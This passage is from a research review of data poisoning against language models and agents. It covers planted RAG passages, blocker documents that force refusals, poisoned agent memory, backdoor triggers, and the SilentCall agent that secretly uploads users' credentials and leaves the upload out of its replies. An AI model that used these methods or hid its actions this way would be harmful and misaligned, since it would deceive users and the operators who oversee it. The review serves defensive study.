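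These rates are high partly because the model received almost no genuine evidence. On the first collection, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted. A model that answers from those passages is doing what its operator asked. When the researchers raised *k* above 5, genuine passages entered the prompt and the success rate fell. It also fell, to between 52% and 72%, when the model was an agent that could search several times before answering.

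*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when planted passages outnumber those with the correct answer. It proposes CorruptRAG, an attack that uses one document per question. The document contradicts the correct answer and states that sources giving that answer are out of date.

### One planted document among honest ones

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested a version of CorruptRAG on GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. He used 921 questions for which the retriever normally found a correct passage, and planted one document for each question. He compared these documents with false passages written in an encyclopedia style, without trying to attract the retriever or discredit other sources.

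Korn tested both on four kinds of system. Standard RAG puts ten passages into one prompt. An agentic system lets the model decide what to search for and when to stop. In a debate system called MADAM-RAG, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debate the answer. A recursive language model writes code to search through whole articles, typically about 2,600 passages, and calls itself on parts of them.

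The attack figures below cover only questions the system answered correctly without an attack, and only cases in which the planted passage reached the system.

| System | Correct answers without an attack | Success of a plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

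In standard RAG, one plain wrong passage among ten changed the answer about half the time. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because such a passage could just as easily be an honest mistake. The plain passage reached the prompt for only 61.5% of questions, whereas the CorruptRAG document nearly always did. Discrediting the other sources raised the success rate further in every system except the debate system, where it made almost no difference.

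The recursive system resisted the attack best, but Korn can't say whether this was because it reasoned better or because 2,600 clean passages outnumbered the false one. Even without an attack, the debate system gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions. This may be partly because Korn had to adapt it to a different kind of model from the one its designers used. He tested only one model, so the table doesn't show how well a more capable one would resist the attack.

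Other tests suggest that no single attack works best on every system. *DenialRAG* (2026) compared its own single-document attack with four published ones on eight models. Its attack was highly effective on several models, but other attacks did better on others. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents its false claim as an update to existing knowledge. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) ran 13 attacks on a range of systems. According to Korn, the benchmark found that poisoned texts also worked on more advanced designs, but that systems based on Anthropic's Claude models were markedly more resistant.

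### Longer documents and reworded questions

Laboratory collections often consist of very short documents. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that real systems split longer documents into chunks, and that a boundary may fall in the middle of the planted text. Half of the text may then be too unlike the question for the retriever to select, or may no longer state the false answer. Attackers also can't know exactly how users will phrase a question, and in the paper's tests, even slight rewording could halve an attack's success.

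That seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues' results. When they had GPT-4 reword the questions, their attack's success rates fell only from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79%. But they had planted five passages per question, so the attack could lose one or two and still supply most of the prompt.

Attackers can plan for splitting and rewording. Hu and colleagues trained a language model, without any access to the target system, to write planted text that still works after both. Under these more realistic conditions, the text was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier attacks at producing false answers, and up to six times as effective at biasing opinions. Operators who test with the older attacks may therefore think their systems are safer than they are.

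Hu and colleagues also suggest that website owners could use this method to protect their pages from unauthorised scraping. The owners would hide misleading text from human visitors but leave it where scrapers would collect it. This is still data poisoning, even though the owners control the pages, because it is meant to corrupt the answers of someone else's system.

### Documents that make a system refuse to answer

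An attacker may plant a document to stop a model from answering a question. A restaurant owner might want an assistant to stop summarising bad reviews, or an employee might want to hide customer complaints from a manager. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming, and the planted text a blocker document. They argue that a refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because models often decline to answer and a refusal gives the user no claim to check.

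They planted one blocker per question and set *k* to 5, so the prompt usually contained four unpoisoned passages. They compared three kinds of blocker on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

- An explicit instruction to refuse worked up to 90% of the time. It was generally most effective when it told the model to claim that it lacked information, and less so when it told the model to cite safety or accuracy.
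- Passages that GPT-4 wrote to suggest that the answer was unknown worked at most 53% of the time.
- Text that a program had altered word by word, keeping whatever moved the system's reply closer to a refusal, worked between 28% and 73% of the time.

The word-by-word method does not need to put an instruction in the document, so a defence against prompt injection may not stop it. But the program tried about 5,000 versions of one document on average (160 rounds of 32). In a real attack, the attacker would have to add each version to the collection to see its effect, and an operator who kept a record of edits would almost certainly notice.

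The finished blockers also transferred poorly, with those made for one of the six models jamming at most 19% of questions on another. The researchers made blockers directly for three commercial models of the time, using ten questions for each. They jammed three questions on GPT-4o-mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Those samples are too small to show whether larger models are safer.

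Models that scored higher on a standard safety benchmark tended to be easier to jam. Shafran and colleagues suggest this is because such benchmarks partly reward reluctance to answer, which the attack exploits. Whether jamming counts as sabotage or a backdoor depends on how one classifies attacks that target chosen questions, and the same problem arises for poisoned training data.

### False content and hidden instructions

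Researchers disagree on what to call these attacks. Shafran and colleagues treat all poisoning of RAG collections as a form of indirect prompt injection. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead use "retrieval corruption" to cover both false passages and hidden instructions.

Defences against hidden instructions, such as training a model to ignore commands in retrieved text, don't help against false claims in that text, because the model is supposed to rely on it for information.

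Zou and colleagues found that instructions to give the attacker's answer worked on 62%, 93% and 71% of the questions in the three collections, while false passages worked on 97%, 99% and 91%. In the first and third collections, the retriever also selected fewer of the instructions than of the false passages, so the results don't show that models accept false facts more readily than they follow instructions.

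The word-by-word blockers fit neither description, since they might not contain any false statements or commands. They are still data poisoning under the definition used here, because someone planted the text to change the answer.

### Agent memory and stored answers

Deleting a false document normally ends the attack, but it does not remove text the model has already written from it. If the assistant saved a summary of ACME's false announcement in the same collection, the retriever may select the summary after the announcement is deleted. The summary may not mention the announcement, so a search for documents that cite it would miss the summary.

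Agents make this more likely because many keep a memory of notes from earlier tasks, which they consult later. Suppose an agent reads ACME's falsified page in March and notes that the company earned $3.5 billion. ACME corrects the page in April. In June, a user asks the agent whether to buy ACME's shares, and the agent retrieves its note. The user never saw the false page, and anyone who checks the page will find it correct.

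*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, puts poisoned memory and poisoned RAG collections in the same class. Both can persist across sessions, and the content may take effect long after it is planted. The class includes only attacks that depend on the stored content, so a hidden instruction that takes effect as soon as an agent opens a page is prompt injection, even if the agent has a memory.

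An operator can restrict who adds documents to a collection, but an agent writes its own memory notes using whatever it has read, so an outsider's claim can still enter memory through the agent. The operator could require each note to record its source and date, so that deleting a bad document also deletes the notes based on it. The agent could also check an old note against its source before acting on it, though this requires another search.

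Truong-Le and colleagues list memory clean-up and the removal of poisoned documents among the ways to repair an agent after an attack. They found 660 links in the literature between an attack on agents and a safeguard. Researchers had tested only 278 of these links, and strong protection was uncommon. The figures cover every class of attack, so they don't show how well memory defences work.

### A clean collection and a poisoned model

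An attacker can compromise a RAG system through its model, without changing its retriever or documents. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who fine-tunes a model for RAG, plants a backdoor in it and delivers it to a customer. The model gives ordinary users normal answers, but when the attacker sends a question containing the trigger, it replies with the retrieved documents in a scrambled form, which the attacker's own model then decodes.

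The researchers built systems around medical conversations, company emails and computer code, using three models of about 3 billion parameters. The attack success rate ranged from 58% to 100%. Three detection methods lowered it by at most ten percentage points, largely because the scrambled output doesn't resemble the documents it came from. The backdoor also remained after further fine-tuning on clean data.

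An extraction counted as successful if the decoded text scored above 0.5 on a measure of overlap with the original, so a 100% success rate doesn't mean that the attacker recovered every document completely. On the code dataset, clean models also passed that threshold between 40% and 44% of the time, because a useful answer about a piece of code often repeats much of it. The results for medical conversations and emails are better evidence, because clean models passed that threshold 1% of the time or less.

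The attack belongs with poisoning at the supplier rather than with retrieved documents, because the corrupted data was the fine-tuning set. By default, 40% of that set was poisoned, which is feasible only for someone who controls all of it. The customer would have to replace the model, because inspecting or deleting documents would not help. The attacker must also be able to query the finished system, so an assistant restricted to a company's staff is safer from outsiders.

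### Failures in deployed products

The experiments above all used systems that researchers had built, but Xiang and colleagues cite two failures in commercial products. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on a web page. Attackers could hijack Microsoft's Copilot because of poor access controls.

Neither case is clearly poisoning by false content. The glue suggestion was a mistake rather than an attack, unless someone published the advice to mislead Google's system. The Copilot case involved taking control of the assistant, which is prompt injection.

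The pizza case shows that false content on a public page can pass through a commercial search engine and model into an answer. An attacker would only need to publish similar content and get it to rank highly.

A test like the one suggested for DeepSeek's R1 can help show whether a chatbot found a planted claim through search or learned it in training. If the claim appears only with search on, and the answer cites pages that contain it, removing those pages from the search results should stop the chatbot from repeating it. If the claim still appears with search off, it is probably in the model's parameters.

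### Restricting sources and write access

The simplest defence is to retrieve only from sources the operator trusts. For a question about ACME's income, an assistant could use only the company's official filings, so a false page on an unknown site would never reach the prompt. However, the assistant can't answer questions that the trusted sources don't cover. The restriction also doesn't help if someone alters a trusted source, as anyone can do on Wikipedia.

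Within an organisation, the operator can limit who may add or edit documents. Korn lists three ways an attacker might get a document into a collection: editing a wiki page, uploading a file to a shared folder, or compromising a source that feeds the collection. Permissions can block uploads by people who don't need to make them, and a review can catch some bad edits. But some collections, such as a database of customer complaints, have to accept text from outsiders.

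An operator of such a database could limit how many of the *k* chunks come from one account or website. With a limit of one, five planted documents from a single author would fill only one place in the prompt. This would make PoisonedRAG harder to carry out, since the attacker would need several convincing accounts, but it would do nothing against an attack that uses one document.

Filters that look for suspicious text have had mixed results. Zou and colleagues tried to detect their planted passages by measuring perplexity, on the theory that manipulated text reads less naturally. But GPT-4 had written the passages in fluent prose, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have removed many clean ones. Removing duplicates had no effect because the five passages for each question were worded differently. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) proposes a lightweight machine-learning filter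 that discards likely attacks before they reach the main model.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found that planted text is harder to detect in some subject areas than in others, so a filter that works well on encyclopedia articles may do worse on technical manuals. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks* reports that combining defences worked best but only partly stopped the attacks.

### Answering from each document separately

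In standard RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so a single passage can discredit the rest. Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, prevents this by dividing the passages into groups and having the model answer from each group separately. It then combines the answers in a way that limits each one's influence.

For short answers, the program extracts the keywords from each reply and counts how many replies contain each one. Repeating a word within one reply doesn't raise its count. The program keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold

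μ = min(α × *n*, β),

where *n* is the number of groups that produced an answer, and α and β are settings that the operator chooses. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose the retriever finds ten passages about ACME and the program puts each in its own group. Two contain nothing useful. Of the other eight, seven give the income as $2.5 billion and a planted one gives $3.5 billion. With α at 0.3 and β at 3, the threshold is the smaller of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 and 3. Only the true figure, which appears seven times, passes. The planted passage can claim that every other source is out of date, but that claim doesn't affect the answers from the other groups.

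This design also allows a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes. In the simplest version, each passage counts as one vote for an answer. An attacker who controls *k′* passages can add at most *k′* votes to the runner-up, so the winner stays the same if it leads by more than *k′* votes among the honest passages. Xiang and colleagues extended this reasoning to keywords and to longer text.

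Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news, compared with 69% for standard RAG. For 38% of the questions, it guaranteed a correct answer even if one of the ten passages was malicious, whatever that passage contained. The other questions had no such guarantee, though attacks on them could still fail. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%.

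The guarantee holds only if useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. If ACME's announcement is the only honest passage that gives its income, one false copy produces a tie. If five planted passages fill all five places in the prompt, as in the original PoisonedRAG test, there is no honest answer to recover. Answering from each passage separately therefore works best for widely reported facts. For a fact that comes from one document, the operator has to protect that document and restrict the sources the system can retrieve from.

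Answering separately also costs more. With ten groups, the system calls the model ten times and then once more for the final answer, whereas standard RAG calls it once. The first ten calls can run in parallel to reduce the delay, but the operator still pays for each one. Putting two passages in each group roughly halves the number of calls and gives the model more text per call, but one planted passage then spoils a larger share of the answers.

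Questions that need facts from two documents are even harder. To say whether ACME earned more than a rival, the model may need both companies' announcements, and if these fall into different groups, it can't answer from either group alone. Sharing information between groups would solve this, but it would also let a planted passage influence the other groups' answers. Korn's debate system allows this exchange, and the CorruptRAG attack still succeeded on 45.5% of the questions that the system could otherwise answer. The debate system also accounted for 259 of the 359 computing hours in his study, mainly because its ten copies of the model ran one after another.

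## Backdoors, which act only when triggered

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. Let *f* be a model trained on clean data and *g* the same model trained on poisoned data. If *x* is an ordinary input and *x* ⊕ *t* is that input with the trigger *t* added, the attacker wants

g(*x*) ≈ f(*x*) and g(*x* ⊕ *t*) = *y\**,

where *y\** is an output the attacker has chosen. In OWASP's missile example, *x* is a picture of a house, *t* is the white cross on the door and *y\** is the label "fighter plane". The first condition says "approximately" because even two clean models, trained separately, disagree on some inputs. Clean accuracy measures how well a model meets the first condition, and attack success rate measures the second.

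Researchers need both figures to identify a backdoor. A camera system that labels every picture as a fighter plane has an attack success rate of 100%, but it has no backdoor, because it also mislabels houses without the trigger. A system that labels all of those houses correctly may be clean. Researchers also need to test the triggered inputs on a clean model. If that model also gives the attacker's output, the poison isn't the cause.

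An agent reads much more than the user's message, so its trigger could be almost anywhere. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a wider definition that allows for this. In simplified notation, the probability that the system takes action *a* is

p(*a* | *s*) = p_mal(*a* | *s*) if T(*s*) = 1, and p_benign(*a* | *s*) if T(*s*) = 0.

Here *s* is everything that can influence the system, including the user's message, retrieved documents, stored memory and the settings of the surrounding software. T equals 1 when the trigger is present. The trigger can be any condition the system can recognise, such as a date or a combination of subjects.

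### How precisely a model learns its trigger

Matsuoka adds that an attacker wants to avoid accidental activation. Clean accuracy is a poor measure of how often that happens, because ordinary test inputs look nothing like the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of three invented words. One model might react only to that phrase and another to any string of invented words, yet both could have perfect clean accuracy and a perfect attack success rate.

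Near-trigger accuracy tests whether a model reacts only to its exact trigger, using a different but similar invented phrase. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The model complied with 96% of the triggered requests and had a clean accuracy of 100%. Its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, so it reacted to about one in fourteen prompts that contained only a similar phrase.

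A backdoor can become more precise when clean training follows the poisoning. In another test, Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained model several batches of entirely poisoned text. Clean accuracy didn't change, but near-trigger accuracy fell. It recovered quickly when clean training resumed, so poisoning a model early in training may leave a backdoor that is harder to find.

### Origins in image recognition

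The idea dates from 2017. Souly and colleagues take their definition of a backdoor from a paper by Xinyun Chen and colleagues, published that year, and Gu and colleagues published BadNets in the same year. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a simple procedure based on BadNets:

1. Choose 5%, 10% or 20% of the training pictures at random, leaving out those that already belong to the attacker's chosen class.
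2. Add a white square, three pixels wide, to the bottom-right corner of each one.
3. Change the labels of those pictures to the chosen class.
4. Train the model as usual.

The marked pictures show many different things and reliably share only the square, so a model can reduce its error on them by learning that the square predicts the label. The researchers then test the model on unmodified pictures and on pictures with the square. The second test leaves out pictures from the chosen class, because a correct label on those would look the same as a response to the trigger.

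Anyone who looked through the training pictures could notice the false labels. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) distinguishes such "dirty-label" attacks from "clean-label" ones, in which every label is true. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes a clean-label attack on a model that learns to act by imitating recorded examples, each of which pairs a video frame with an action. The researchers added a red square to 5% of the frames already labelled "gas", so that the model would associate the square with accelerating. A square five pixels wide worked about as well as any larger one.

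### Who supplies the trigger

The choice of trigger determines what the attacker must do once the model is in use.

| Trigger | Example | Who puts it in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase | A few invented words in a prompt | The attacker, directly or through a page the model reads |
| Visual mark | A small square in a picture | The attacker, by marking the picture or the object |
| Topic | A news event from after the model's training | Anyone who mentions it |
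| Date | A particular year | The operator's own software |
| Working environment | A company's name in a file path | The victim's own computer |

A rare phrase gives the attacker the most control, because hardly anyone will type it by chance, but the attacker has to get it into the model's input each time. A date trigger requires no action from anyone, and every copy of the model changes its behaviour at once. Triggers can also be less tangible. In a review of earlier work, Souly and colleagues list sentence structure, writing style and punctuation as examples.

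In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a rare string of characters with an environmental trigger. They trained agents that write commands for a computer to run, and planted a backdoor that made the agents download and run a program from the attacker's server. One version responded to the rare string, and the other to any file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee of that company might include in an ordinary request.

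The agents also reacted to paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data. After the first round of fine-tuning, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with familiar ones. The model had learned a general pattern, which would suit an attacker targeting a whole company.

A backdoor with a broad trigger is also easier to discover. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, a coding agent inserts security flaws when it recognises signs of an American software project, such as its naming conventions. They note that this backdoor might activate so often that the developer would catch it during testing. The attackers could instead use a passphrase, which insiders would place in the target's files, or require both an American project and a second condition, such as a specific company's name.

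### Effects and how researchers choose them

A backdoor can make a classifier give a wrong label, or make a language model produce gibberish, comply with harmful requests, write insecure code or leak data. These effects harm different people. Someone who uses a trigger to get forbidden instructions gets what they asked for, and others are harmed. When an agent leaks a user's data, the user is the victim and does not know that a trigger was present.

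A backdoor's effect also determines when researchers can measure it. During pretraining, a model has not yet learned to refuse, so it will continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. To test a backdoor that removes refusals, researchers would have to finish pretraining and then train the model to refuse, for every version of the experiment. Souly and colleagues therefore tested pretraining with backdoors that make the model produce gibberish or switch from English to German. A clean model rarely does either unprompted, so they could check for the backdoor at any point in training.

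Insecure code is harder to study because the right flaw differs from one program to the next. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that always produces essentially the same command. They say it is an open question whether poisoned pretraining data could teach an agent to insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits just as durably.

### What an operator would notice

An operator may see no sign of a backdoor until the trigger appears. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall* with an agent that carries out software tasks by running commands. In their scenario, the attacker trains the agent and publishes it for others to download, so the poison enters at the supplier.

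They generated about 9,000 conversations and made two copies of each. One copy had a date before 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. The other had a 2026 date and one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. They fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on both sets, and trained comparison models on the clean copies alone.

The poisoned 8-billion-parameter model uploaded the credentials in 99.7% of 1,000 test conversations with a 2026 date and in 0.6% of conversations with earlier dates. It chose the right command for the user's actual task 89.3% of the time, versus 87.5% for the comparison model. None of its replies to triggered requests mentioned the upload.

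The researchers had copied the replies in the poisoned conversations from clean versions, which contained no upload. The model learned from these replies not to mention the upload, though the researchers never rewarded it for the omission. Before fine-tuning, the model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies when the researchers placed the same command and its result in the conversation.

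An operator who read only the agent's replies would therefore see a competent assistant. Someone who read the command log could see the upload, though in 95% to 97% of cases it appeared alongside the command the user wanted. Users who trust an agent may approve its commands automatically and never look at the log.

Benchmark scores would not have revealed the backdoor either. The poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged within a point of the original across 18 benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter versions scored about six points lower than their original, but harmless fine-tuning can also lower scores. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on clean data, its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering in the required format. A poisoned version scored higher than this clean one, at 75%.

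Once a backdoor activates, how easily people notice it depends on what it does. A user would notice gibberish immediately, but the operator might dismiss it as a glitch, especially if nobody could reproduce it without the trigger. A security flaw in generated code looks like an ordinary programming mistake. In the scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, the agent keeps the number of flaws within the normal range for machine-written code, and its developer takes nine months to discover the problem.

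Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone planted it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural" Trojans. These arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from clean data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

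### The 72-model experiment

Souly and colleagues based their figure of 250 documents on models of four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for a total of eight combinations of model size and dataset size.

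The researchers tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They trained each of the resulting 24 set-ups three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

They measured the effect by perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens, to which a model assigns the probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*, it is

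perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50, as if the model were choosing each time among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, an increase that corresponded to visibly broken text.

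With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. The researchers found that 100 documents were too few and tested no number between 100 and 250, so the minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere in that range.

The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard 12 billion. The smallest dataset had only 6 billion tokens, so the share there was 0.007%. The same 250 documents worked across datasets that differed in size by a factor of more than 40.

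The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, particularly with 500 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, so at the halfway point a small model and a large one had seen about the same number of them but very different amounts of clean text.

### Other tests of the count

Souly and colleagues used the language-switching backdoor to check that the result didn't depend on gibberish. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its original training and continued training it with the backdoor, varying the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

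Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made them less efficient. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch, so 50 examples in a single batch produce one adjustment, while 50 spread over different batches produce 50. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. This favours outside attackers, whose documents would normally end up scattered across batches.

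They ran similar tests on fine-tuning, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on three kinds of examples: helpful answers to harmless requests, refusals of harmful requests, and harmful answers to harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required.

They also fitted an equation to these results. With *n* examples in total, of which *β* are poisoned,

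attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*).

According to this equation, an attacker who wants a success rate of 80% needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers caution that other equations could fit the same data, so this one shouldn't be used to predict results for much larger datasets.

Fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service gave similar results. For the switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. But the number needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step. In datasets of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number from 90 to 20. The number is therefore nearly constant across dataset sizes only if the rest of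 the training method stays the same.

Poison placed at the start of fine-tuning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. When placed at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well if the learning rate was constant, but not if it had fallen close to zero by then.

### Why the count could matter more than the share

One possible explanation is that clean data rarely contains the trigger. Training on a document adjusts the model to predict that document better. A clean page without the trigger gives the model no information about what should follow the trigger, so a billion such pages do little to undo what the model learned from 250 poisoned ones.

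A false claim about a familiar subject, such as a planted figure for ACME's income, competes with every genuine page that gives the real figure, and more genuine pages should mean more competition. If the explanation is right, the share should matter more for such claims than for backdoors with rare triggers.

The explanation still needs testing. A direct test would add clean documents in which ordinary text follows the trigger. The results would strongly support the explanation if these documents raised the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs and the same amount of other clean text did not.

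Existing results only partly fit the idea that clean data has no effect on a backdoor. Pythia learned a language-switching backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches, whether it had previously seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean ones, so earlier clean training gave it no resistance. But clean training after the poison slowly weakened the backdoor, even though the clean text did not train the model against it. Poison spread through the whole of training may work well partly because new poisoned examples keep restoring the backdoor as clean data weakens it.

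Another possible explanation is that larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from their larger datasets. In the main experiment, model size and data mostly grew together, so the two effects are hard to separate. The runs with half and double the data changed the dataset but kept the model the same, as did the fine-tuning tests. Model size can't explain those results, although it may still contribute in the larger models.

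Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently in 161 fine-tuning runs on the 4-billion-parameter model. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when those examples made up nearly half of the dataset. With about 1,000 or more, most runs did. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training error had backdoor success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

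Installed backdoors were more precise when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones. In those cases, 31 of 36 activated on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. Clean examples seem to teach the model when not to act. An attacker therefore needs enough poison to install the backdoor, but not so much that the model also misbehaves on ordinary requests and reveals the attack.

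This also means an operator can't protect a model just by adding clean data, because that would leave the backdoor in place and might make it more precise.

Theoretical work suggests that the poisoned share of the data matters as well as the count. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simple, mathematically solvable model in which a larger poisoned share strengthens the response to a weak trigger but can weaken the response to a strong one. The share also affects general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* measured how much worse poisoned models became at predicting clean text, and found that this damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. That study didn't measure whether any backdoor worked, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues.

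### A harder behaviour, tested through to the finished agent

Souly and colleagues acknowledge two large gaps in their experiments. Gibberish and language switching are simple effects, and more complex behaviour might require more poison. They also did not give their pretrained models the kind of further training that a company would do before release. In a small simulation of such training, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared from Pythia.

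Hu and colleagues addressed both gaps. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, by fine-tuning it on examples, training it on human preferences and rewarding it for completing command-line tasks.

They gave the finished agent each test request 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent produced the malicious command at least once. This standard is generous because an attack that worked on 2% of attempts would count as successful on about 48% of requests. They justify it by noting that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The table gives both measures for the 4-billion-parameter agent.

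| Trigger | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Clean models never produced the command, and without the trigger, poisoned ones produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts. The backdoor worked more often in larger models. With the file-path trigger, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, although all three had trained on the same amount of clean and poisoned text. This is evidence that size itself makes a model easier to poison.

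The agent may have obeyed the file-path trigger much more often because the malicious command suited those requests, though the gap could have other causes. The requests with a file path asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a program is a natural step in that kind of task. The requests with the rare string were for unrelated jobs, such as checking when a file had changed, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing.

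Poisoned documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as fact worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant gave the command. With the file-path trigger, poisoning with conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of requests. The more effective style is also harder to filter out, because a plain statement in a technical document is less conspicuous than a stray chat transcript.

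Much smaller amounts of this poison had little or no effect in most runs. The next table shows the share of requests for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. A dash means the researchers report no run.

| Model size | Trigger | Training tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
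| 0.6 billion | File path | 15 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 40 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | File path | 100 billion | 0.0% | – | – |

Poisoning with 250 documents, which was enough to produce gibberish in the earlier experiment, had no effect here. These documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained only 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier experiment. But length doesn't explain the whole difference, because the runs with 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens and still succeeded on at most 1.4% of requests. A more complex behaviour, further training or both seem to increase the amount of poisoned data required.

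These results don't show whether the required number stays constant as datasets grow. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates for the three sizes were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which track neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied widely. With 0.1% poison, the rare string's success rate in the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The most successful combination, the file-path trigger in the largest model, has no results between 250 documents and the full dose of roughly 500,000, so the number an attacker would need could lie anywhere in that range.

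Banerjee and Aarne go well beyond the evidence when they write that the 250-document finding suggests a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. The largest model in either pretraining experiment had 13 billion parameters. Vassilev and colleagues cite the training data of a model 40 times larger, with 520 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but they observed this trend only between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

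## Sabotage, which shows on ordinary inputs

Sabotage makes a model behave badly on inputs its users normally send. It needs no trigger, so anyone who asks about the affected subject may get a bad answer. Since every model makes mistakes, researchers measure sabotage by comparing the poisoned model with one trained the same way on clean data.

Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" more narrowly, for attacks that lower a model's capabilities, and classify a model with a planted political bias as "subverted". Both kinds of attack count as sabotage here because neither needs a trigger.

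### What users would see

General degradation raises the error rate on every subject. A shop's support assistant might misread more questions and write more code that fails, and complaints of every kind would increase. Banerjee and Aarne call this relatively straightforward to detect.

Poison can also reduce a model's accuracy on one subject without affecting the rest. A medical assistant might book appointments correctly but get drug doses wrong. If 1% of the questions it receives concern doses and its accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points.

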